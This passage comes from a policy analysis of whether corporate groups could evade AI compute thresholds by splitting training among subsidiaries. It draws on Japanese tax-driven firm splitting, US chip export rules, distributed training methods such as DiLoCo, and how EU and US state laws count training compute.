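| $1 billion | 21 | 3×10^27 | 30 | 300 |
| $10 billion | 21 | 3×10^28 | 300 | 3,000 |

This makes a fixed compute threshold harder to avoid as training grows. The compute used for notable AI systems has doubled roughly every six months since 2010, according to Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). A group whose training compute grew at that pace would need four times as many subsidiaries each year to keep each one under the threshold. If lawmakers raised the threshold to keep up with the frontier, the number of subsidiaries needed would stay small.

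### Japanese companies and the value-added tax

Firms divide themselves to stay under limits of this kind. In one well-documented case, Onji (2006), in *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds*, examined how Japanese corporate groups reacted to a new value-added tax.

Japan introduced the tax in April 1989 at a rate of 3%. A company normally hands over the tax it collects from customers, minus the tax it has paid to its suppliers. To spare small businesses the bookkeeping, the law let companies with annual sales of up to 500 million yen (about $3.3 million) assume that their taxed purchases equalled 80% of their sales. These companies owed 0.6% of sales. A company that really bought less than 80% collected more tax than it paid out and kept the difference. If *s* is its sales and *v* is the share of sales that the company adds in value itself, its yearly gain was

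3% × *s* × (*v* − 20%).

For a typical manufacturer, *v* was about 35%. It gained about 2.3 million yen ($15,000) a year if its sales were right at the limit, and nothing if they were slightly above it. A manufacturer with sales of 1 billion yen could therefore gain about 4.6 million yen a year by splitting into two equal companies.

Onji compared sales before and after the change in an annual survey of listed companies and their Japanese subsidiaries, about 14,800 companies a year in total. By 1990, the share of companies with sales between 400 and 500 million yen was 8.7% higher than in 1988, after adjustment for changes in industry, workforce and other characteristics. The share with sales between 500 million and 1 billion yen was 5% lower. The increase below the limit is only weakly significant statistically, but the fall above it is clearer. When Onji ran the same test on 1998 and 2000,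 after lawmakers had lowered the limit to 200 million yen, neither change appeared.

Companies could also have ended up below the limit by turning away business, so Onji looked separately at 7,619 subsidiaries that 1,842 parent companies founded between 1985 and 1998. Because Japan was in an economic boom when the tax began and groups were founding companies of all sizes, Onji measured whether the proportion of small ones rose. In the two years after the tax took effect, a new subsidiary was about 7 percentage points more likely to have sales below the limit than one founded before the reform was expected. Onji estimates that between 10.7% and 12.7% of the companies that groups founded from July 1988 to March 1991 were founded because of the tax.

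One of the groups Onji describes is S-Line, a trucking business. In November 1988, as the tax bill was passing the lower house of parliament, S-Line founded a subsidiary with the same legal representative, address and telephone number as an existing subsidiary. Their combined sales were 529 million yen, so a single company would have been just over the limit. S-Line founded another trucking company in 1990 and merged it into the existing subsidiary in 1994, after lawmakers had reduced the tax advantage.

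The Japanese rule resembles a compute threshold per legal entity in the ways that matter for the proof. A company got the full advantage below the limit and none above it, and in most cases the law assessed each company in a group separately. Groups responded quickly, with splitting peaking 8 to 16 months after the tax began. Onji finds that a gain of only $10,000 to $25,000 a year per company was enough to make a group split.

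However, mainly the smaller groups responded. Onji found no significant effect among subsidiaries of the larger parents, for which such sums mattered less. Contrary to Onji's expectation, the industries with the most to gain did not respond more strongly on average. Tax-motivated splitting cost the government about 22 billion yen in 1990, or 0.5% of the tax's revenue. Most of the benefit from the small-business rules went to companies that had not split to get it. The provisions against splitting were also weak, which Onji attributes to politics.

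AI training differs most from the Japanese case in the kind of business. Many of the Japanese groups separated their transport operations, which could run fairly independently of the rest of the company. Two trucking companies with half the lorries each can carry roughly as much as one company with all of them, but a frontier developer's training may not divide as easily. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten such developers in the United States, so an authority would be much more likely to notice a split than the Japanese tax office was among thousands of small companies.

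### Chip allowances per recipient

A closer precedent in AI policy is the AI Diffusion Framework, a chip export rule that the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in January 2025. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with several exceptions, including one for small quantities. In countries that were neither close US partners nor under a US arms embargo, a buyer could receive chips with up to 26.9 million units of "total processing performance" each calendar year without a licence. Total processing performance is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) calculated in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that this allowance came to 1,699 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

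The limit applied to each "individual ultimate consignee", which BIS defined as the entity that owned the chips. BIS also capped each of these countries at 790 million units for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. But CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* points out that purchases under the small-quantity exception did not count towards the cap. Thirty separate owners, each buying the maximum, could therefore have acquired more computing power in one year than the cap allowed the whole country over three.

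A large user that qualified for BIS's "universal" authorisation could install no more than 7% of its computing power in any one country outside the close partners. For this limit, BIS added up the computing power of the user and all its parents and subsidiaries. The small-quantity exception had no such provision. BIS looked at a buyer's parent only to exclude groups with headquarters in an embargoed country or Macau, and each buyer had to certify only how much it had received itself.

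In their account of this exception, headed "The Loophole", Patel and colleagues pointed out that the Chinese company Huawei had already used a complicated web of shell companies, which have no real business of their own, to obtain chips and chipmaking equipment. They expected the US government to be unable to prevent the same thing under the new rule. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, raised a similar concern in *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), writing that smugglers could make several purchases just under the limit, each worth about $40 million. The rule counted all of one owner's purchases in a year together, whoever sold the chips, so smugglers would have needed buyers with different owners to do this. Anthropic also wrote that Chinese firms were rapidly setting up shell companies in third countries.

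Anthropic proposed lowering the limit. In its comment to the Commerce Department, it conceded that small orders had legitimate commercial purposes and that the right figure would have to balance trade against smuggling. A compute threshold involves the same trade-off. If BIS had halved the limit, splitting would still have brought an advantage, though matching the cap for a whole country would have taken 59 owners instead of 30. More of the ordinary buyers would also have needed licences.

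The rule did not last long enough to show how buyers would have behaved. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, the same month companies were due to begin complying. The warnings about shell companies therefore remain predictions, although they came from observers who knew how earlier export controls had failed.

The decision not to enforce the rule led to another dispute about which company in a group should count. In May 2026, the Commerce Department issued guidance to stop shipments of AI chips to Chinese firms outside China. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said that overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies had been buying Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips without a licence, "very likely at scale", according to Reuters' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*. An Nvidia official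 told Freifeld and Potkin of Reuters that the guidance changed nothing for the company, because the department had already sent it a letter imposing a licence requirement. The dispute did not involve a size limit, so it shows only that a group's legal structure can affect who may buy chips.

The chip allowance is a closer parallel to AI training than the Japanese tax is, because it limited computing power. At their rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training, 1,699 H100s would perform about 5×10^25 operations in a year, half of the 10^26 threshold. But thirty companies could buy chips separately and later move them into one data centre, where the chips would work as well as if a single company had bought them all. Four subsidiaries that have each done a quarter of a group's training may have no comparable way to combine the results.

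## The case that a training run cannot be divided like a loss

The case against applying Galichon's result to compute thresholds is that a group can leave its losses divided but has to combine its training compute to get the model it wants. In the example with 21 subsidiaries, each can owe its own band of losses indefinitely, because the parent has no use for the loss as a whole. A group that spends 3×10^26 FLOP, however, wants the model that this much compute can produce, and four subsidiaries working separately would produce four smaller models instead.

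### Why the total stays the same

Compute is additive. If one piece of training takes *c*₁ operations and another takes *c*₂, the two together take *c*₁ + *c*₂, no matter who owns the chips. The example group's four shares of 0.75×10^26 FLOP therefore add up to 3×10^26 FLOP.

A supervisor with four accurate compute reports could add them up to get the training run's total. VaR reports cannot be combined this way. After the split into 21 subsidiaries, each company correctly reports a VaR of zero, but a supervisor could not work out the group's risk from all 21 reports because it depends on how the subsidiaries' losses are related, which a single company's VaR does not measure.

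The proof that a threshold per legal entity rewards splitting still holds, but it concerned the rule's burden, not the amount of compute. Compute is still a sound measure even though the per-entity trigger fails, so lawmakers can repair the rule by changing which total they compare with the threshold. If they count compute per model, dividing the work among companies no longer lowers the total, and small developers such as universities stay exempt.

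VaR can be repaired similarly, by applying it to the group's combined loss. The supervisor then needs a model of how the losses of many businesses move together, whereas adding up computing operations requires no such model.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that new methods of spreading training over distant sites affect how developers can use compute but do not reduce how much of it they need.

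### What a smaller share of compute buys

Scaling laws give a rough idea of what a group would lose by training several small models. An early one, which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues published in 2020 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, relates a model's prediction error *L* to its training compute *C*:

*L* is proportional to *C*^−0.05.

The error here is the "loss", which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen. A model with a tenth of the compute has a loss 10^0.05 times as high, or about 12% higher. The table shows the effect of dividing 3×10^26 FLOP equally among separate models, assuming that the undivided model would have a loss of 2. Its numbers are only an illustration, because researchers have since revised the fit. The last column restates the loss as "perplexity". A perplexity of 7.4 means that the model's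 predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 7.4 equally likely tokens.

| Separate models | Compute for each (FLOP) | Loss of each, compared with one large model | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3×10^26 | the same | 7.4 |
| 4 | 0.75×10^26 | 7% higher | 8.5 |
| 10 | 0.3×10^26 | 12% higher | 9.4 |
| 30 | 0.1×10^26 | 19% higher | 10.7 |

Owning ten of the smaller models does not make up the difference. Averaging the predictions of ten identical models changes nothing. If the models differ, the average will be somewhat better than a typical model's prediction, because some of their mistakes cancel out. But averaging does not remove the mistakes they share, and models of the same size and design, trained on similar text, are likely to share many.

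If a group trains four models instead of one and its loss is only 7% worse, that difference could matter little for one ability and be decisive for another. A sceptic could cite the small figure as evidence that the group sacrifices little by splitting, but loss and ability are unevenly related. Heim and Koessler note that a gradual improvement in loss can come with a jump, or at least an apparent jump, in what a model can do, since people often care about results that are either right or wrong, such as the exact answer to a mathematical problem. For a few tasks, researchers have even found that models with a lower loss did worse.

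The curve also covers only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and developers reward the better attempts. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pre-training, but stresses that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A group might divide reinforcement learning more easily than pre-training.

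Heim and Koessler consider compute thresholds hard to circumvent because of the same link between compute and ability. By contrast, they say, a developer might be able to lower its model's score on one benchmark, a standard test for models, without making the model much less capable. They treat better algorithms as ordinary progress, not circumvention.

By this argument, the example group's four separate models are not a loophole, because an independent company could have trained any one of them without facing any duties. If lawmakers were right to impose no duties on that company, they lose little by imposing none on the subsidiaries. This reasoning works for dangers that come from a single very capable model. It is weaker for dangers that grow with a developer's total activity, such as the danger of many people depending on its products. It also would not satisfy Ball and Ramakrishnan,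 who want the law to regulate developers instead of models.

If the group combines the subsidiaries' work into one model, a law that counts compute per model will attribute all 3×10^26 FLOP to that model. If it keeps the models separate, each is weaker than the one it wanted. To avoid both outcomes, the group would need to get the abilities of a large model from several small ones without creating any single model that used all the compute.

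### Training one model in turns

Several companies can train one model by working on it in turn. During training, engineers regularly save the model's parameters and the state of the training process in a file called a checkpoint, so that they can resume after a fault. Large runs depend on checkpoints. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, cite Meta's Llama 3 405B, whose training on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours.

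Four subsidiaries could take turns training a model, each doing a quarter of the run and passing the model on at a checkpoint. If they used the same chips, data and settings, the model would be as good as if one company had done all the training, and the group would need no extra compute. But there would be only one model, trained with a total of 3×10^26 FLOP.

In the published cases, a developer releases a finished model and another company trains it further, usually with far less compute. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that such fine-tuning usually took around 1% of the compute used in pre-training. Apart from one small robotics model, the highest figure they knew of was about 14%. When the developer uses 99% of the total compute, dividing that total between the two companies does little to keep the developer below a threshold.

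INTELLECT-2, released in 2025, is an example from reinforcement learning. The start-up Prime Intellect took QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it further on problems whose answers a computer could check. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), more than 800 computers contributed to the run. Generating attempts at the problems took four times as much compute as updating the model. Much of this work is easy to divide, because each computer can write attempts without waiting for the others, even with a slightly outdated copy of the model.

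The result was again a single model, INTELLECT-2. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which it seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though they could not tell whether the cause was the dispersed training or a more general weakness of such methods.

Training compute is commonly estimated as six operations per parameter per token of training data. Alibaba trained the model underlying QwQ-32B on about 18 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 3.5×10^24 FLOP. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures, is Grok 4's, which used about 5×10^26 FLOP, more than a hundred times as much. But compute is an imperfect guide to who is at the frontier, because most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, according to Kaplan.

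### Training one model at several sites

Companies can also train one model together at the same time. In the most common arrangement, data parallelism, each site has a complete copy of the model and processes a different part of the data. Each site calculates an adjustment to the parameters, the sites average their adjustments, and every copy receives the same update. In ordinary training, this happens after every batch, so the copies stay identical.

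Leading developers already do this across their own buildings and data centres. Kryś and colleagues name OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as models trained across several data centres, although the companies have not published the distances between them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a test in which Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

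Epoch AI also analysed a much larger hypothetical run of 5×10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the compute of Grok 4. The developer would complete it in about 100 days using 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. Processing each batch would take nearly five seconds, and the sites could exchange their results in less than a quarter of a second. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, training would take at most five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

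These estimates assume very fast private connections. Over a home internet connection, Epoch AI calculates, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 in the ordinary way would take 5,000 years. DiLoCo, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023, reduces the traffic by letting each site work alone for many steps before it exchanges anything. Let *θ* be the parameters that all *M* sites start from, and *θ*ₘ the parameters that site *m* has reached after, say, 100 steps. The site's change is

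Δₘ = *θ* − *θ*ₘ,

and in the simplest version the sites calculate their next shared starting point as

*θ*(new) = *θ* − *η* × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / *M*.

The number *η* sets how far the shared model moves. If it is 1, the new model is the average of the sites' copies. DiLoCo works better with momentum, where each update also continues some of the movement from earlier ones. After each update, the sites copy the new parameters and start again. In the original DiLoCo experiments, up to 500 steps could pass between exchanges with only a small reduction in performance.

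DiLoCo also shows that sites train one model rather than several if they regularly exchange updates. Exchanging updates after every step is ordinary training, while never exchanging them produces *M* separate models. When the sites exchange updates every 30 or 100 steps, their copies diverge in between but return to the same parameters at each exchange, so the work of all the sites goes into one model.

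INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect and its partners trained in 2024, used DiLoCo with 100 training steps between synchronisations. Up to 14 groups of chips took part at once. They trained for about 38 minutes and then synchronised for about eight, so the chips spent 82% of the time training.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest run of this kind over the ordinary internet up to March 2026. At least 70 participants contributed at some point, with an average of 17 contributing to each update. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Participants sent only the most important changes, heavily rounded, which made each message more than 146 times smaller. Each exchange took 70 seconds after 20 minutes of computing, so the chips were busy about 94.5% of the time.

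The finished model roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres and released in 2023. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, it scored 67.1% and Llama 2 70B scored 65.6%. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6% and Llama 2 70B scored 84.3%. It was trained on about half as many tokens, but Lidin and colleagues caution that the models also differed in their data and training methods.

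Avraham and colleagues split the model itself, Pluralis-8B, into seven consecutive stages, each consisting of some of the model's layers. Data passed through the stages in order, from computer to computer. Over 40 days, 330 computers took part, most of them with consumer graphics chips, and none ever held the complete model. Counting compute per participant would show 330 small contributions and identify nobody as having trained a model, even though together they produced a single model with 8.6 billion parameters.

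The table compares these runs with one of Google's own experiments, using the estimate of six operations per parameter and token.

| Run | Participants or groups of chips | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | A threshold of 10^26 is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | up to 14 at a time | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6×10^22 | 1,700 |
| Google's test of Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) | 8 | 5 billion | 1 trillion | 3×10^22 | 3,300 |
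| Covenant-72B (2026) | at least 70 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8×10^23 | 210 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 330 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6×10^22 | 3,900 |

All of these runs also fall below the European threshold of 10^25, even when all the compute is added together, so none of the participants needed to split training to stay under a limit.

Dividing the work has two drawbacks. First, chips may sit idle while they wait for data. This costs money but doesn't raise the compute total, because idle chips perform no operations. Pluralis-8B processed 63% as many tokens as an ordinary H100 cluster with the same computing capacity would have, so its contributors needed about 1.6 times the capacity. Second, the model may learn less from each operation. If so, the compute total rises, because the developer has to train for longer to get the same result.

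Estimates differ on how much extra compute a split run needs. Epoch AI calculates that using DiLoCo to train across eight sites instead of one is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute, so a developer would need 1.5 times as much. On the same curve, four sites would need about 1.3 times as much. The example group would then need 3.9×10^26 FLOP, or about 0.98×10^26 per subsidiary, which would put each subsidiary 2% below the threshold instead of 25%.

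*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025), the source of Epoch AI's figure, also reports results more favourable to dividing the work. It emphasises that DiLoCo often did better than ordinary training on the same amount of data, and confirms this with models of 4 and 10 billion parameters, for which DiLoCo cut communication by a factor of more than 100. The two findings are compatible if DiLoCo starts with an advantage that shrinks as sites are added.

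Most early tests of DiLoCo compared only the loss. In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), Acker, Becker and colleagues warned that researchers had hardly examined how such models perform on practical tasks, especially after fine-tuning. Douillard, Rush and colleagues partly filled this gap in April 2026 with *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. They trained a model with 5 billion parameters on eight groups of chips at Google, which exchanged parts of the model in the background without waiting for one another. The model averaged 69.8% on seven text tests, compared with 70.1% for ordinary training, and the scores on images were just as close. Models of up to 9 billion parameters gave similar results.

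Douillard and colleagues also found an advantage in dividing a run. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, ordinary training did useful work only 58% of the time, even when it could continue without the failed chips. Dividing the chips into eight loosely connected groups raised this to 88%, because a failure in one group did not stop the others. For a very large developer, dividing a run may therefore have little engineering disadvantage, or even a net advantage, although nobody has published a test of this method near 10^26 FLOP.

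Volunteers are unlikely to reach that scale soon. According to Epoch AI, the largest active network of this kind could perform about 9×10^17 useful operations per second at the end of 2025. At that rate, 3×10^26 FLOP would take more than ten years, whereas a frontier data centre would need about twelve days. Epoch AI found that such projects had been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training, but did not expect them to catch up this decade. Its main doubt was whether they could gather enough chips, but a corporate group with the compute for a 3×10^26 FLOP run already has them.

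The group may not need several sites either. Kryś and colleagues classify training runs by the number of parties and the number of locations. They treat one combination, many parties in one location, as hypothetical. Four subsidiaries that each owned a quarter of the chips in one building would fit it. The chips would exchange data as quickly as if one company owned them all, so the run would avoid the slowdown that comes from training across distant sites.

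In autumn 2024, Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* listed as an open question whether data centres with different owners could share a training run, while suggesting that developers might find many ways to divide 10^26 operations. Runs since then have shown that they can share one for models of moderate size. A group can divide the work on one model among companies at little cost, so engineering difficulty will not protect a threshold. The remaining argument is that the work still produces one model with one compute total, which helps only if the law counts that total.

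### Merging separately trained experts

Some methods combine models that different teams trained without exchanging anything during training. Most use a mixture of experts, a design in which a model contains several subnetworks, called "experts", and a small component called a router chooses which of them process each token.

In 2024, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues at Meta published Branch-Train-MiX, a method for combining separately trained copies of one model. They made copies of Llama 2 7B, which was already trained, and trained one on mathematics, one on computer code and one on Wikipedia, with no communication between them. They then combined the copies and the original into a single model. They kept the feed-forward layers, where the copies differed most usefully, as separate experts and averaged the remaining parts. A final round of joint training trained the router to choose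 which expert to use.

In 2025, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and partner universities presented FlexOlmo, which needs no joint training. It is designed to let organisations contribute to a model without sharing their data. Each organisation trains its own expert alongside a fixed copy of a public model, which keeps the experts compatible, and the developers then merge them. The largest version had 37 billion parameters, with 20 billion active for any one token. Shi and colleagues report that their merged model outperformed an ordinary mixture of experts trained with the same compute.

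This comes closer to dividing a training run as a firm divides a loss, because each contributor can work alone until the end. But the experts have to start from a common model that somebody has already trained. In Branch-Train-MiX, that model took about 8×10^22 FLOP. If the common model for a frontier system took more than 10^26 FLOP, the company that trained it would exceed the threshold before any branching began. To avoid this, the group would have to keep the common model small and put more compute into the branches. Specialised branches can add knowledge of their own subjects, but these experiments used around a thousandth of the threshold and give little reason to expect that branches could replace most of a frontier model's general training.

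Even if they could, the group would end up with one model. That model's training compute would include the compute used for the common model, every branch whose parameters it contains and any joint training, so the example group's total would still be 3×10^26 FLOP.

### Distillation from a larger model

In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student can become much more capable than is typical for its own training compute, because it learns from worked answers instead of discovering them.

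In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, to produce most of about 800,000 training examples. It then trained six smaller models from other developers on them. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for DeepSeek-R1. The same starting model reached only 47% when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning instead of on these examples.

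Distillation weakens the link between compute and ability that Heim and Koessler rely on, but it does not let a group obtain a frontier model by splitting training. Before the example group could distil a model trained with 3×10^26 FLOP, some company would have to train that model, and that training run would exceed the threshold. The student would be a second model, smaller and usually somewhat weaker. If the teacher came from another developer, a single company could train the student without creating subsidiaries. A law still has to settle whether to count the teacher's compute toward the student's total.

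A group could also train four models of 0.75×10^26 FLOP and distil all of them into a fifth. This would combine their different strengths in one model, and the student might do better than any one of its teachers. But each teacher would lack whatever abilities the larger run would have added. The DeepSeek result is not evidence that the student could gain those abilities anyway, because DeepSeek's students learned from a model that was already better than they were.

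### Teams of smaller models

The remaining possibility is to keep the models separate and have them work together by voting on an answer, checking one another's work or dividing a task into parts. The group would then own several models, none of them trained with more than 0.75×10^26 FLOP.

How much a team gains depends on the task. Suppose that each of four models has a 30% chance of solving a problem, that their failures are independent, and that a computer can check the answers. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7^4, or about 76%. The gain is much smaller if all four tend to fail on the same problems, and there is no gain if none of them can solve the problem.

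In *More Agents Is All You Need* (2024), Li, Zhang and colleagues had Llama 2 13B answer each school mathematics problem 15 times and took the most common answer. This did about as well as a single answer from Llama 2 70B, which took more than five times as much compute to train. So small models can sometimes match a large one. However, these models were modest even in 2024, and the problems had short answers, which make votes easy to count. A long piece of research, in which each step depends on the one before, offers fewer chances to outvote a mistake.

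The 15 answers also came from a single model, so the gain came from extra computation when the model was used, not from splitting its training. Four separately trained models might make more varied mistakes and so gain more from working together. If such a team came to match a model trained with 3×10^26 FLOP, a threshold applied to each model separately would not cover it, whatever the group's legal structure. The threshold would then have to apply to the developer's total compute, and it would matter again whether the law treated the subsidiaries as one developer or four.

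## What the laws in force count, and what a split would change

The EU, California, New York and Illinois all count compute per model, so a group cannot bring one large model under the threshold by splitting its training across subsidiaries. The laws are less clear about which company then owes the duties. California and New York define the responsible developer partly by how much compute that developer used, which brings back some of the weakness of a threshold applied to each legal entity.

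As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have ruled on a training run split among affiliates. The European Commission has published its interpretation of the EU rules. The American laws have no official interpretation on this point, so any answer about them has to come from their wording.

### The EU AI Act

Article 51(2) of the AI Act applies its threshold of 10^25 FLOP to the "cumulative amount of computation used for" a model's training. That total is the same whoever performed the computation, so the threshold can be applied without treating affiliates as one company. It also does not depend on revenue.

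The duties fall on the model's provider. This is the person or body that develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. If four subsidiaries train a model for their parent company and the parent sells it, the parent is the provider. A provider based outside the EU has the same duties.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the details of the count. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Under their timetable, the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. In May 2026, the July 2025 version was still the only one on the Commission's website.

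As a general rule, providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data that the provider keeps private. If a provider generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. A provider that merges or averages the weights (parameters) of several models, or starts from existing weights, must also count the compute that produced those weights. Compute used for safety tests and failed experiments does not count.

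These rules count all four shares toward the model's total, whether the subsidiaries train in turn, passing the weights from one to the next, or at the same time, combining their weights or updates. The European Commission also treats any later development by the provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's life, so a new stage of training doesn't restart the count.

Providers should estimate the total before the main training run begins, and they must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold. A group that plans one run in four stages knows the total when the first stage begins.

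A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can still face the heavier duties. The Commission may designate it as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The provider of a model above the threshold may argue that the model is not among the most advanced.

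### The one-third test for modified models

In the European Commission's view, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

If the original model took 3×10^25 FLOP to train, a company that uses another 0.6×10^25 FLOP (20%) to modify it does not become a provider, but one that uses 1.2×10^25 (40%) does. Because the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties. The new provider's documentation only has to cover the modification.

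If the modifier can neither learn nor estimate the original model's training compute, it instead uses a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3×10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3×10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third.

The test leaves a gap just above the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 0.9×10^25 FLOP and an unrelated company modifies it with another 0.25×10^25, or 28% of the original compute. The finished model took 1.15×10^25 FLOP in total, but the first company's model stayed below the threshold and the second company added less than a third of the original compute. The guidelines do not name a provider for the finished model. The gap is narrow, since a single modification below the one-third mark cannot take a model from below 10^25 to more than about 1.33×10^25.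 The Commission could also still find the change significant, because the one-third figure is only indicative.

This test applies only to a company that is distinct from the original provider and does not act on its behalf. Four subsidiaries that train a model in turn, following one plan for the same parent, probably fail that condition, although the guidelines do not discuss corporate groups. The European Commission also mentions control over the weights as an important factor in deciding who made a modification.

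Even if the condition were met, the test would cover most of the group's work. With equal shares, the second subsidiary adds 100% of the compute already in the model, the third adds 50% and the fourth adds exactly a third. Only the fourth would fall outside the test, which requires more than a third. If "original model" means the one the first subsidiary trained, the fourth also adds 100%, so the test would cover it too. The guidelines do not specify which meaning applies.

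### Distilled models

The European Commission counts much less compute for a distilled model than for a merged one. It leaves out the compute used to train the teacher model but includes the compute used to generate the student's training data with the teacher, unless that data is public.

Suppose a developer has a teacher model that took 3×10^26 FLOP to train and uses 500 billion parameters per token. The developer uses it to generate a trillion tokens of private training data for a student model, then keeps a tenth of them. Generation takes about two operations per parameter per token, so generating the full trillion adds about 10^24 FLOP to the student's total. If the student has 30 billion parameters and also trains on 10 trillion ordinary tokens, its own training adds about 1.8×10^24 FLOP. The total of 2.8×10^24 FLOP is less than a third of the threshold, although the student has learned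 from a model trained with thirty times the threshold amount.

A group that trains four models with 0.75×10^25 FLOP each and merges their weights into a fifth must count at least 3×10^25 FLOP for the fifth model. If it instead distils the four into a fifth model and spends 0.5×10^25 FLOP on the student and its data, it counts only that 0.5×10^25. The exception for distillation is hard to reconcile with the general rule that all compute behind a model's capabilities should count, and the Commission notes that its list of exceptions may change.

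If the developer sells the teacher model in the EU, the model's own compute total still puts it over the threshold there. It is less clear whether the threshold applies if the developer keeps the teacher in-house. The Commission treats a model as on the market if its developer uses it internally for work essential to a product or service for others. Training a student model for sale could fit that description, but the Commission's guidelines do not mention this case.

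### California, New York and Illinois

The three American laws use almost the same definitions. California's governor approved SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it has applied since January 2026. Counsel Stack, a legal database, reproduces its definitions. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its amended wording is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly passed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It requires large developers to register from January 2027, and from 2028 they must also publish a safety framework and undergo yearly audits.

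Each law covers a "frontier model", a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, the same figure as in Biden's revoked Executive Order 14110. The count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A "frontier developer" trains such a model or starts its training. In New York and Illinois, every frontier developer must publish a basic report when it releases a model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

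The heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", defined in all three states as one with revenue above the $500 million limit. In New York, a large developer must write and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of its risk assessments and register with the state. All three laws count affiliates' revenue together with the developer's, but none does the same for compute.

Using a subsidiary in another state would not exempt a model from these laws. New York's law covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the three laws apply to any developer whose models users in those states can access. Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP today, but the firm cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

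Federal law could still displace these rules. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a light national standard, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) names New York's and California's laws as possible prime targets. In June 2026, two House members proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators were also working on a bill that would override state laws.

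Neither proposal had become law by early December. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expected the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterm elections but thought a federal standard was possible.

### "Trained, or initiated the training of"

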